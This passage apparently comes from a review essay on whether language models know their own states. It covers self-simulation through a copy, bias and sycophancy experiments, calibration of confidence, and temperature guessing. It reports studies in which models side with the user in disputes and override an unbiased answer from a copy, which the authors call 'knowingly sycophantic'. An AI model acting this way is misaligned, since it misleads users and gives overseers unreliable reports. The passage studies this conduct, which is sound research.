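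Singh and colleagues accept that the results of Binder and Plunkett hold up well on privileged access, but they also require that a model represent its own states as states, and neither result shows this. Extracting the "u" from "Fuji" is an ordinary operation on a word. The reports of weights could come from a stored description, such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings", which the model acquired while learning to choose like Macbeth. Researchers could test this by altering the model's hidden states while it chooses, so that it temporarily weighs ceiling height differently without new training. The model's report should change with the choice if it is based on the choice itself, but not if it comes from a stored description.

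## Imagining one's own answer and actually asking for it

A model can try to predict internally what it would say to a different prompt, as the models that Binder and colleagues trained seem to do. It can also send that prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply. Asking the copy is much more accurate, but anyone with access to the model could do the same.

### Early tests of hypothetical consistency

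Chen and colleagues tested hypothetical consistency in 2022 and 2023 with multiple-choice questions. They recorded how four OpenAI models continued 400 passages from Wikipedia and 400 opening lines from everyday dialogues. They then showed a model the text again, with a phrase such as "my next 3 words would be" and five options: its own continuation, those of the other three models, and the real one from the source. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. One passage, about a quilt signed by celebrities, broke off after the word "Other". The options included "notable figures whose", the largest model's own continuation, and "famous quilts include".

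The three smaller GPT-3 models did no better than guessing. The largest, davinci-003, was right 26% to 31% of the time on Wikipedia and 30% to 37% on dialogue. GPT-4 reached 59.9% on dialogue when the options were six words long, but only 17.9% to 27.4% on Wikipedia.

These models are now years out of date, and the test measured recognition more than prediction. A model could do well just by picking the continuation it found most probable, which under greedy decoding would usually be its own. The models GPT-4 was compared with were also much weaker, so its own words may have stood out.

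### Decisions with race and gender removed

It should be harder for a model to predict its answer to a prompt that leaves out information it already has. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests this on Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 with 65 scenarios. Each scenario ends in a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and yes always favors the person. Two genders and four races give eight versions of each scenario, or 520 prompts. A further version leaves out race and gender and uses "they". The experimenters could check the model's predictions against its actual answer to that version. They could not do this with a human employer, who cannot forget a candidate's race.

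Christian and Mazor adapted the scenarios from a dataset by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, rewriting them as templates so that only race, gender and the grammar that depends on them change. In the original dataset, other wording had varied too. In one scenario, a 60-year-old military recruit was "young", "old" or "elderly" depending on the version.

They measured each response in logits, as

x = log P(yes) − log P(no)

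If yes and no are the only possible answers, the probability of yes is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the model's response in logits. A response of 0 means 50%, and if adding race and gender raises it to 1.34, yes becomes 79% likely. The same distance changes the probability less when the model is already confident. A response of 8 means 99.97%, and lowering it by 3.85 still leaves 98.4%. Christian and Mazor report distances in logits, not how many decisions changed, so a large distance need not mean that many applicants got a different answer.

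### Asking a model to imagine not knowing

Christian and Mazor tried three instructions: not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, and to say what the decision would have been without knowing them. In a fourth condition, the user asked for a version of the scenario without race or gender, and the experimenters supplied a correct one as the model's reply. The user then told the model to answer from that version alone, as if it had never seen the original. The table gives the average distance from the truly blind answer for each condition, in logits.

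| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What if you hadn't known? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every intervention moved the answers further from the blind ones, and asking directly for the blind answer moved them furthest. Yet the instructions partly reduced the average bias between groups, and with the redacted version neither race nor gender had a significant average effect. Both can happen if an instruction shifts the answers for every group. Suppose the blind response is 1, and the model gives 3 for men and 2 for women. An instruction that moves both to 6 removes the gap between men and women but raises the average distance from the blind response from 1.5 to 5. Similarly, when Qwen was asked what it would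 have decided without knowing the demographic information, it became much more inclined to say yes, especially where its blind answer was no.

In individual scenarios, an instruction could reverse the bias. GPT-4.1 favored male applicants for a scholarship by 0.67 logits, but favored women by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have said without knowing the applicant's gender.

Some of the distance between the hypothetical and blind answers may come from the wording of the question rather than a failure to set knowledge aside. The blind answers came from a plain question, while the hypothetical condition asked a different one, and the experimenters also started Qwen's reply with different words. A good control would be to ask the hypothetical question about a scenario that already lacks race and gender. If the answer moved about as far, the wording would explain the distance. The group differences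 are more reliable evidence, because all eight versions of a scenario share the same wording.

### Sending the question to a copy

Christian and Mazor then offered the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy. Its description told them that the copy was exactly the same model version and would not see the earlier conversation. The models decided for themselves whether to use it, and did so at these rates:

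| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
| What if you hadn't known? | 8% | 35% |

Even when asked what they would have said without knowing, the models usually answered without asking the copy, though the tool was designed for such questions.

When the models did ask, their prompts were often not blind. Under the last two instructions, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but 33% and 18% of its calls contained gendered pronouns. For Qwen, the figures were 78% and 65%, and its calls sometimes named the race or gender as well. Some calls described the person but omitted the question, as if the copy could see the conversation.

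To find out what a model does with a truly blind answer, Christian and Mazor wrote correct redactions into the conversation as if the model had sent them. They showed it a reply of "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, and measured its final answer each time. They then weighted the two runs by how often the copy really gives each reply:

P(final yes) = b · d₁ + (1 − b)(1 − d₀)

Here b is the chance that the copy says yes, and d₁ and d₀ are the chances that the model follows a yes and a no, respectively. If b is 0.7 and the model follows either reply 95% of the time, it ends up saying yes 68% of the time.

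Both models "overwhelmingly deferred" to the copy, though the paper gives no rate for this part. Their final answers were closer to the blind ones than in any other condition, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. The formula largely guarantees this, because a model that always defers will match its blind answers exactly. So the experiment measured willingness to follow the copy, which is useful for fairness but requires no insight. A company could get the same benefit by redacting each application with an ordinary program and using the blind answer.

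### Disputes in which the user is one of the parties

Christian and Mazor ran a similar test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates who disagree about cleaning. Every prompt contained both sides' accounts in full, and only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. They measured how much more support a party received when the user was that party rather than the opponent.

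The difference was 16.10 logits for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. With differences this large, a model that would otherwise find a dispute evenly balanced sides with the user more than 99% of the time, whichever party the user is. Instructions left Qwen's bias above 11 logits. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most of them, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.94 logits *against* the user.

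The models used the tool poorly on their own in this experiment. Qwen almost never called it. GPT-4.1 called it 20% to 70% of the time, most often when it had no instruction to avoid bias, and both models often sent the copy too little information. Christian and Mazor therefore again supplied the copy's replies, with random letters in place of "me" and "them". Qwen followed the copy's reply 94% of the time when that reply favored the user and 89% when it didn't. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 83% and 76%. (The paper also gives Qwen an overall rate of 85%, which must be a mistake, since an average of 94% and 89% can't be lower than both.) Some sycophancy remained, though much less than with instructions alone.

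Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they had an unbiased answer in front of them and overrode it. But a constant push toward the user of about 0.3 logits in Qwen and 0.2 in GPT-4.1, added to a strong tendency to follow the copy, would produce roughly the same rates without any knowing sycophancy. The model also had to work out which letter stood for the user, and if it lost track, it might fall back on its usual preference. They are right, however, that the override is visible in the transcript, whereas a bias in a direct answer is not.

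### Whether written reasoning would help

In all the main measurements, the models had to answer in a single word. Christian and Mazor lifted that restriction only to see whether the models would call the tool, and then recorded the calls, not any imagined answers. They therefore did not test whether a model could work out its blind answer by reasoning in writing. The redacted rewrite comes closest to such a test, since a careful chain of thought might include one, but the model had no chance to deliberate about it.

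Other experiments that allowed written reasoning give little reason for optimism. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to forecast events using only what they could have known before 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes and had to pretend they hadn't. The rest happened later, so the models didn't know the outcomes. They scored each forecast as (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

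If pretending worked, the models would do equally well on both sets of events. The instruction to pretend closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets, and adding a chain of thought did not close the rest. In three models trained to reason, the remaining gap was 0.086 with direct answers and 0.097 with a chain of thought. In the other six, it was 0.064 and 0.067. More than 98% of the chains mentioned nothing from after the cutoff, so the models appeared to have followed the instruction.

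The two sets contained different questions, so the comparison is less controlled than Christian and Mazor's. But human forecasters found the sets about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243. The larger gap in the reasoning models is harder to interpret, because they may remember more about past events and so have more to suppress.

Reasoning also did little to help a model predict how its verdict would change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had models judge, for example, whether a house with a given floor area and number of rooms cost more than $1.5 million. They then asked for the smallest change to the house that would reverse the verdict, and tested the changed version in a new conversation. DeepSeek-R1 70B, which reasons in writing, proposed a change that worked in 21.4% of cases. When prompted to predict its own verdict on each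 candidate as it reasoned, it did so, but its success rate rose only to 23.3%. Poor self-prediction may not be the only reason for failure, since the task also requires searching for the smallest change. Mayne and colleagues found the right answers by asking each model about all 1,600 possible houses.

Reasoning also does not make a model disregard race and gender without being told to. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) gave three models 41,404 usable pairs of profiles that differed only in sex or race, with thinking off and on. The models gave the two profiles different verdicts in 1.7% of pairs with thinking off and 8.6% with it on. Turning thinking on created 3,508 mismatches and resolved 620.

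Many of the new mismatches may reflect instability rather than prejudice, since changing one word can change the course of a long chain of thought. In predictions of income, the new mismatches favored men and women about equally often. But in predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend, QwQ-32B predicted a new offense only for the non-white version in 269 of its 351 new mismatches. Pan and colleagues did not run a control that changed an irrelevant word, and they did not ask the models to imagine not knowing.

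*Strangers to Themselves* includes three frontier models with reasoning off and on. When they saw the exact test questions, reasoning helped two of the three predict their own behavior. It helped about as much when they predicted the behavior of capable AI agents in general, so the gain probably came from reading the questions more carefully. No study seems to have combined a written chain of thought, an instruction to imagine not knowing something, and a comparison with the model's answer to the same scenario when it actually doesn't know.

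### Is an answer from a copy self-knowledge?

Suppose a model sends a copy of itself an application with the applicant's race removed, receives the answer "Yes", and reports that it would have answered yes without that information. The report is true and about the model, so it is self-knowledge in the ordinary sense. People learn about themselves in a similar way when they watch recordings of their own conversations.

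Asking a copy is not privileged access, though, because the employer using the model could send the same redacted prompt and read the same reply. Song and colleagues explicitly rule out cases where a third party could prompt the model and draw the same conclusion just as easily. The copy is like the thermometer in their example of the person with a fever.

The model needs the user's conversation to write the redacted prompt, and an outsider may not have that conversation. This gives the model privileged knowledge of the conversation, but not of itself. Singh and colleagues count self-simulation inside the network as privileged because an observer cannot recover the simulated answer from the prompt. When the model calls a copy of itself instead, the answer appears in the transcript, where an observer can read it.

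Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition is harder to apply, because it requires that the state a report describes helped cause the report. If the state is a disposition stored in the weights, the copy has it too. The disposition caused the copy's answer, which caused the report, so the report may qualify. If the state has to occur in the same run as the report, the report doesn't qualify.

The model's only evidence that the tool calls a copy of itself is the tool's description. If the developer had connected the tool to a different model, the first model would probably report the other's answer as its own. Christian and Mazor's results hint at this, because the models mostly followed both "Yes" and "No" answers in the same scenario, even though in many scenarios a real copy would very rarely have given one of them. Secretly swapping the copy for another model would show whether a model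 can recognize that an answer is unlike its own.

Christian and Mazor expect calls to a copy to remain useful as models improve, because a larger model also has a larger self to simulate. They say models are "almost by definition" unable to simulate themselves with high fidelity. This claim seems too strong for short answers, since a network may not need all its capacity to choose between yes and no, and models have already learned through training to predict some properties of their own replies.

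How well a copy predicts a model's behavior also depends on the question the copy is given. In *Strangers to Themselves*, running a model on invented scenarios similar to the real tests predicted its behavior in those tests poorly, with a correlation of 0.14. Showing the model the real questions and asking how it would behave did somewhat better, at 0.24.

Asking a copy of the model works best for questions about behavior, because what the copy does directly answers the question. But asking the copy whether it can feel pain only produces another self-report, which is subject to all the same doubts as the model's own.

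## Reports of confidence and sampling temperature

A model's report that it is 90% sure of an answer is easier to test than a report that it feels pain, because researchers can find out whether the answer is right. They can also check what a model says about its sampling temperature, since they set the temperature themselves. Nobody can check a report of pain, even if many copies of the model repeat it. Written reasoning might make reports of confidence and temperature more accurate, either by giving the model better access to its own internal states or just by adding useful evidence to the text.

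### Scoring ten answers

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

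Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.19.

A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Six of the ten answers in the table are right, so the ECE would be zero if the model had reported its overall success rate, 60%, as its confidence every time. AUROC, which Ri and colleagues used for their refusal probes, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.625 for the answers in the table and would be 0.5, the same as guessing, if the confidence were always 60%.

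The *Brier score*, the squared-error score that Li and colleagues used for forecasts, combines the two aspects, and lower is better. It is 0.27 for the answers in the table and 0.24 for a constant confidence of 60%, so overconfidence can hurt a model's score more than telling right answers from wrong ones helps it. AUROC is the most relevant of these measures to self-knowledge, though a model could do well on it just by recognizing hard questions.

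### Confidence after slow thinking

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four 32-billion-parameter bases. The models answered 1,000 questions sampled from each of six sets, two of trivia-style facts and four of harder multiple-choice problems. Each model had to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and then choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

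On the factual questions, reasoning hardly changed accuracy, so more right answers can't explain the improvement. The results for three pairs on TriviaQA, one of the factual sets, were:

| Ordinary → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
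| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |

The Qwen pair shows why ECE alone can mislead. From Qwen2.5 to the reasoning model, ECE fell by two thirds but AUROC barely rose. Qwen2.5 gave more than 80% of its answers a confidence level of 85% or 95%, while the reasoning model used a wider range. The reasoning model was mainly less overconfident, and only slightly better at telling which answers were wrong. GLM improved in both respects.

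The main tables give identical figures for Qwen3 with thinking on and for QwQ, another reasoning model, so one set is probably a copying error. This is unfortunate because Qwen3 was the only model tested with thinking both on and off using the same weights.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to "slow thinking", which includes considering alternatives, checking and backtracking. In one chain, R1-Distill-Qwen kept the correct answer, Cleisthenes, throughout. Its confidence rose when it wrote that Cleisthenes had also created the council of 500, fell when it brought up Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out. To test whether this happens generally, they cut chains off at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the chain, while that of ordinary models did not improve consistently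 and sometimes got worse.

They also had GPT-4.1 remove particular elements from R1-Distill-Qwen's chains, then asked the model for its confidence again. On TriviaQA, the results were:

| What the model had in front of it | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chain | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| No hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
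| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 |

The passage assessing confidence came last, so removing it only required cutting the chain short. This made little difference, so thinking about the question mattered more than thinking about confidence. Removing alternatives and backtracking damaged a chain the most, but it also left a one-sided case for the final answer, which would make almost any reader more confident. These edits changed the model's stated confidence even though its weights and the question stayed the same, so its confidence depended a good deal on the text of the chain.

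Non-reasoning models also improved when the researchers showed them three examples of slow thinking. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Qwen2.5's ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 and its AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784. This involved no training, so the style of reasoning can improve calibration by itself. Adding "Wait" to the end of a reasoning model's chain to make it continue did not reliably help.

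### Fewer admissions of ignorance

Yoon and colleagues made sure every response contained an answer, whereas Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, counted how often models declined to answer. Across SimpleQA and a second set of factual questions, the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered. A version trained on long reasoning chains left 76, and one with further reinforcement learning left 63. At 14 billion parameters, the corresponding counts were 1,136, 102 and 103. DeepSeek-V3 declined 480 questions and the reasoning model R1 declined 81.

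The smaller models gained little accuracy from the extra attempts. On SimpleQA, the ordinary 32B model scored 5.3% and its two reasoning versions scored 7.3% and 6.8%, while accuracy fell slightly at 14B. R1 gained more, scoring 29.7% to V3's 21.4%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that small reasoning models may be less able to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The models may also simply be more willing to guess when they suspect that they don't know. Their stated confidence would help to distinguish these explanations. At 32B, its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.615 for the ordinary model and 0.611 and 0.615 for the reasoning versions. These figures cover only attempted questions, so the reasoning models were scored on many questions that the ordinary model had skipped. They still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the ordinary model, which did so only modestly. This suggests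 that their willingness to guess changed more than their self-knowledge.

Zeng and colleagues agree with Yoon and colleagues that reasoning models are better calibrated on problems that need reasoning, but higher accuracy explains much of the improvement in ECE. The last column below estimates average confidence on AIME, a mathematics competition, by adding the ECE to the accuracy. This estimate is exact if a model is overconfident at every confidence level.

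| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 90% |
| Skywork-32B (further reinforcement learning) | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 70% |

R1-Distill's average confidence was probably no lower than Qwen2.5's, but its ECE was half a point lower because its accuracy had caught up with its confidence. Skywork is a better example of improved calibration because it was less accurate than R1-Distill yet had a lower ECE and a much higher AUROC.

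### Doubts and confidence in the chain

Reasoning models also write more expressions of doubt, but these are a poor guide to errors. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label nine behaviours in 15,282 responses from 15 models with three to nine billion parameters. For each behaviour, they compared accuracy with and without it:

Lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

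Thinking models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of responses, depending on the benchmark, and ordinary models in 4% to 28%. In text-only tasks, responses that acknowledged uncertainty were 13.9 percentage points less accurate than those that didn't, possibly because models express doubt about hard questions. But when Qwen3-4B answered the same mathematics problems eight times each with thinking on, its accuracy differed by only 0.6 points between responses with and without expressed doubt. For that model, expressed doubt was of little use in predicting whether a particular attempt was wrong.

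This fits what Yoon and colleagues found when they removed hedges. R1-Distill became overconfident, but its AUROC rose, so the hedges had lowered its confidence without helping it separate right answers from wrong ones.

Calibrated confidence, by contrast, was strongly associated with success. Text responses labelled as showing calibrated confidence were correct 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without the label. On repeated attempts at the same problem, the difference was 31 percentage points with thinking on and 52 for the ordinary model.

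The labelling could produce those figures even if the model had no self-knowledge. GPT-4o applied the label when a response's certainty fitted the strength of its reasoning. A model that always sounded certain would therefore get the label only when its reasoning was sound, so the label would predict success even though the model's confidence never changed. GPT-4o also saw the correct answer while labelling, which probably made the association look stronger. In a fairer test, a judge who hadn't seen the correct answer would rate only how confident each response sounds, and researchers would then check whether the ratings predict accuracy.

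Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, measured confidence separately from the facts in a chain. Eight models read documents that contradicted what they had learned, such as one that called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. One prompt introduced the document in conversation, after the model's own answer, and another told the model to rely on its own knowledge. Each model wrote its reasoning, then rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then gave an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 largely accepted the claim about Seki under the first prompt and rejected it under the second. Both responses mentioned that he was an astronomer, had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar, and both gave a confidence rating of 4.

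When a model gave opposite answers to the same question, its two chains of reasoning were usually still similar. In 71 such cases, their average similarity was 0.784 on a measure of how close texts are in meaning, compared with 0.817 for chains that led to the same answer and 0.140 for chains about unrelated questions. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

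There was no reason for the model's information about Seki to change between the two prompts, so the stable facts don't show that its reasoning was false or irrelevant. The prompts gave different instructions for treating the document, and a short remark about which source to trust could explain the different answers. But someone who read only the list of facts would have little basis for predicting the answer.

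The confidence ratings were slightly more informative. On obscure questions, their correlation with whether the model had known the fact before seeing the document was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The models also tended to follow the document more when they gave lower ratings. Claude was an exception when all the prompts were combined, because it often followed the document with high confidence when told to rely on its own knowledge. Turning thinking on did not clearly change the link between confidence and decisions in Claude or Gemini.

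A confidence rating may also reflect what a model is about to do more than whether its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models answer, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to commit to the answer or abstain. In 14 of 16 tests of reasoning models, confidence was more closely related to that decision than to correctness, with median shares of variance of 0.25 for the decision and 0.06 for correctness. This could reflect a model's knowledge of its own disposition, but the model could also see its chain of thought during both the rating and the decision, so both could come from reading the same text.

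Newer models are not always better at reporting confidence. On a narrow task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the correlation between Claude Fable 5's confidence and its correctness was only 0.119. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's ratings averaged 88 out of 100 and varied so little that they carried almost no information about individual answers.

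### Guessing one's own sampling temperature

Few models are likely to have direct information about their sampling temperature. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the least likely one drops to 2% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 16% at 1.5. A program makes this adjustment after the network has computed its probabilities, so the temperature affects the network only through the tokens that the program picks.

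When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and use that sentence to judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", described the imagery as unconventional, and answered "HIGH".

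They count this as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, and the model reached a correct report by reasoning about that sentence. They wanted to clarify the concept, so they gave examples and no accuracy rate. They acknowledge that the model was sometimes wrong.

Song and colleagues suspected that the model was judging how creative the sentence was, regardless of the cause. They asked two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or a sentence of no specified kind about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature. Three of them also reported a high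 temperature more often after writing about an imaginary creature than after writing about elephants.

They then tested for privileged access, using sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5:

- *Self-reflection*: a model writes a sentence and judges its own temperature in the same reply.
- *Within-model prediction*: the same model, in a new conversation, sees the sentence and a description of the request, and judges the temperature of whichever model wrote it.
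- *Across-model prediction*: a different model does the same.

If a model had privileged access to its temperature, it should judge that temperature more accurately than a different model that sees the same text. But self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction, and accuracy was no better than chance in any condition. Models also judged their own sentences no better than other models' sentences.

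However, the design made good accuracy hard to achieve. High and low temperatures were equally common for every kind of sentence, so a model that always answers "high" after a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one would be right half the time on those sentences, which were about two thirds of the total. Even if it were right 80% of the time on the remaining, unspecified sentences, its overall accuracy would be only 60%. Results for the unspecified sentences alone would be a fairer test of the original example. Self-reflection was also at a disadvantage because the model wrote its judgment at the temperature it was judging, while the predictions used a temperature of 0.

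A model could in principle have an advantage here because it can compute the probability it assigned to each word of the sentence, whereas another model would assign somewhat different probabilities. One short sentence may provide too little evidence for the model to use this advantage, which would be more likely to show over a few paragraphs.

The models' reports were right no more often than guesses, which counts against Comșa and Shanahan's example even under their own definition, since it requires an accurate report. The results don't refute the definition, which a model would still meet if it could reliably infer its temperature from a longer text.

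### Giving the chain to a second reader

The same test would help explain why slow thinking improves calibration. Researchers could remove a model's stated confidence from its chain, show the rest to a second model, and ask it how likely the answer is to be right. If the second model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the first model's does, the improvement probably came from evidence in the chain. The first model might still have some introspective access, but that access would not have improved its confidence judgments beyond what a reader of the chain could achieve.

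Other evidence shows that models rely on such text. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt into models' reasoning and measured how often they passed the question to a tool instead of answering it themselves. Doubt made them use the tool more often than confidence did, and in 16 of 18 experiments a sentence in the model's own voice had at least as much effect as one attributed to an expert. The models had some sense of their own ability. Without an inserted sentence, they usually used the tool more often on questions they would get wrong on their own, but the median difference was only 5.6 percentage points.

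Even a very simple outside reader can match a model at predicting whether the model will solve a problem. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked models whether they could solve a problem before attempting it. They repeated the question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as the model's confidence. Their outside reader was a simple classifier that counted features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as length and words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the model would succeed. The last column uses the average yes-or-no answer of all the models tested.

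| Benchmark | Model | Its own confidence | Classifier | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.788 | 0.532 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.703 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.630 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.539 | 0.657 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.619 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.683 | 0.751 |

The classifier won on three benchmarks and lost on three. It had the advantage of being trained on examples of right and wrong answers, but it couldn't understand the text, so a capable model would be a much stronger reader. The average of all the models beat the model's own confidence on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro, where they were nearly equal. Much of a model's confidence therefore seems to reflect how hard a question is for language models in general.

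Moran and Whiting, who also dispute how Yoon and colleagues interpret their results, found that reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a mathematics problem, often solved it in their chain and reported the outcome. Their confidence then came from doing the task rather than from knowing their abilities in advance. This matters less for practical purposes, since a student who checks a sum before saying "I'm sure" gives a more useful report than one who relies on a feeling. But anyone who read the student's working could give the same report, so it need not involve introspection.

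In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) used a full language model as the outside reader. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to a broad set of exam questions were right. When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen predicted better than Llama, even for Llama's own answers. Qwen knew more of the correct answers, though, so it may have been checking Llama's answers rather than detecting how sure Llama was.

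Hiding the answers removed that advantage. Llama then predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama got 78.3% of the questions right, so predicting "right" every time would have been just as accurate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether either model could tell which questions Llama would miss.

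A better comparison comes from Qwen3-8B, a smaller model trained on the records of eight models. It judged answers from Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model whose record was not in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.877, slightly above the 0.861 that Qwen3-32B achieved on its own answers, and its ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B. Although Qwen3-32B had no training for this task, the result shows that another model can judge a reasoning model's answers at least as well as the reasoning model itself does.

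Neither experiment settles what slow thinking adds. Moran and Whiting asked for confidence before the attempt, and most of the models in the table had no reasoning training. Xiao and colleagues measured the probability of the word "yes" rather than a confidence level that the model wrote after reasoning. Yoon and colleagues did not compare their reasoning models with an outside reader. A further experiment could use Qwen2.5 as the outside reader for R1-Distill-Qwen, since the two have the same base and about the same accuracy on TriviaQA. Qwen2.5 would judge R1-Distill-Qwen's answers with and without the chains, to show how much the chains contribute.

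R1-Distill's AUROC was already 0.689 without a chain, so the chain can't explain all of the model's ability to judge its answers. The rest may come from information inside the model that is also available elsewhere. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that a classifier reading a model's hidden states could predict whether its answer would be right after only a few tokens of reasoning. The classifier might be detecting how hard the question is. In mathematics, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that classifiers reading a different model's hidden states for the same question predicted correctness about as well as those reading the model's own.

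Training can make confidence depend on something more specific to the model. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy. On questions similar to the training data, their confidence tracked accuracy, but on less similar ones it tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer. Answer consistency is a fact about the model, so reporting it is a form of self-knowledge. However, a model can repeat the same mistake and be confident in it. An outsider could also measure consistency by sampling many answers, but this would take much more computation than a single report. The report might therefore count as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition, which compares the model with outsiders that use no more computation.

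There is also some evidence that self-reports have a real advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that the advantage of a model's own explanations also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. The advantage therefore can't come only from a model having seen its own chain of thought, though the similarity explanation still applies.

One way to keep the chain from serving as evidence is to ask for confidence before the reasoning starts. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes this from confidence after answering, because the first estimates the chance of solving the problem and the second estimates the chance that a particular answer is right. The two need separate scoring, since a model can be well calibrated in reporting high confidence before it attempts a kind of problem it usually solves, and also in reporting low confidence in the answer it then produces. Another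 way to exclude the chain as evidence is to alter a model's activations while leaving the text unchanged, and see whether its stated confidence changes.

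## Noticing changes to one's own internal activity

Researchers can alter a model's internal activity without altering the text it reads. If they then ask the model whether anything has changed, they know the right answer. They can also ask before the model has written anything, so it can't guess from its own text.

### Adding a concept to a model's activations

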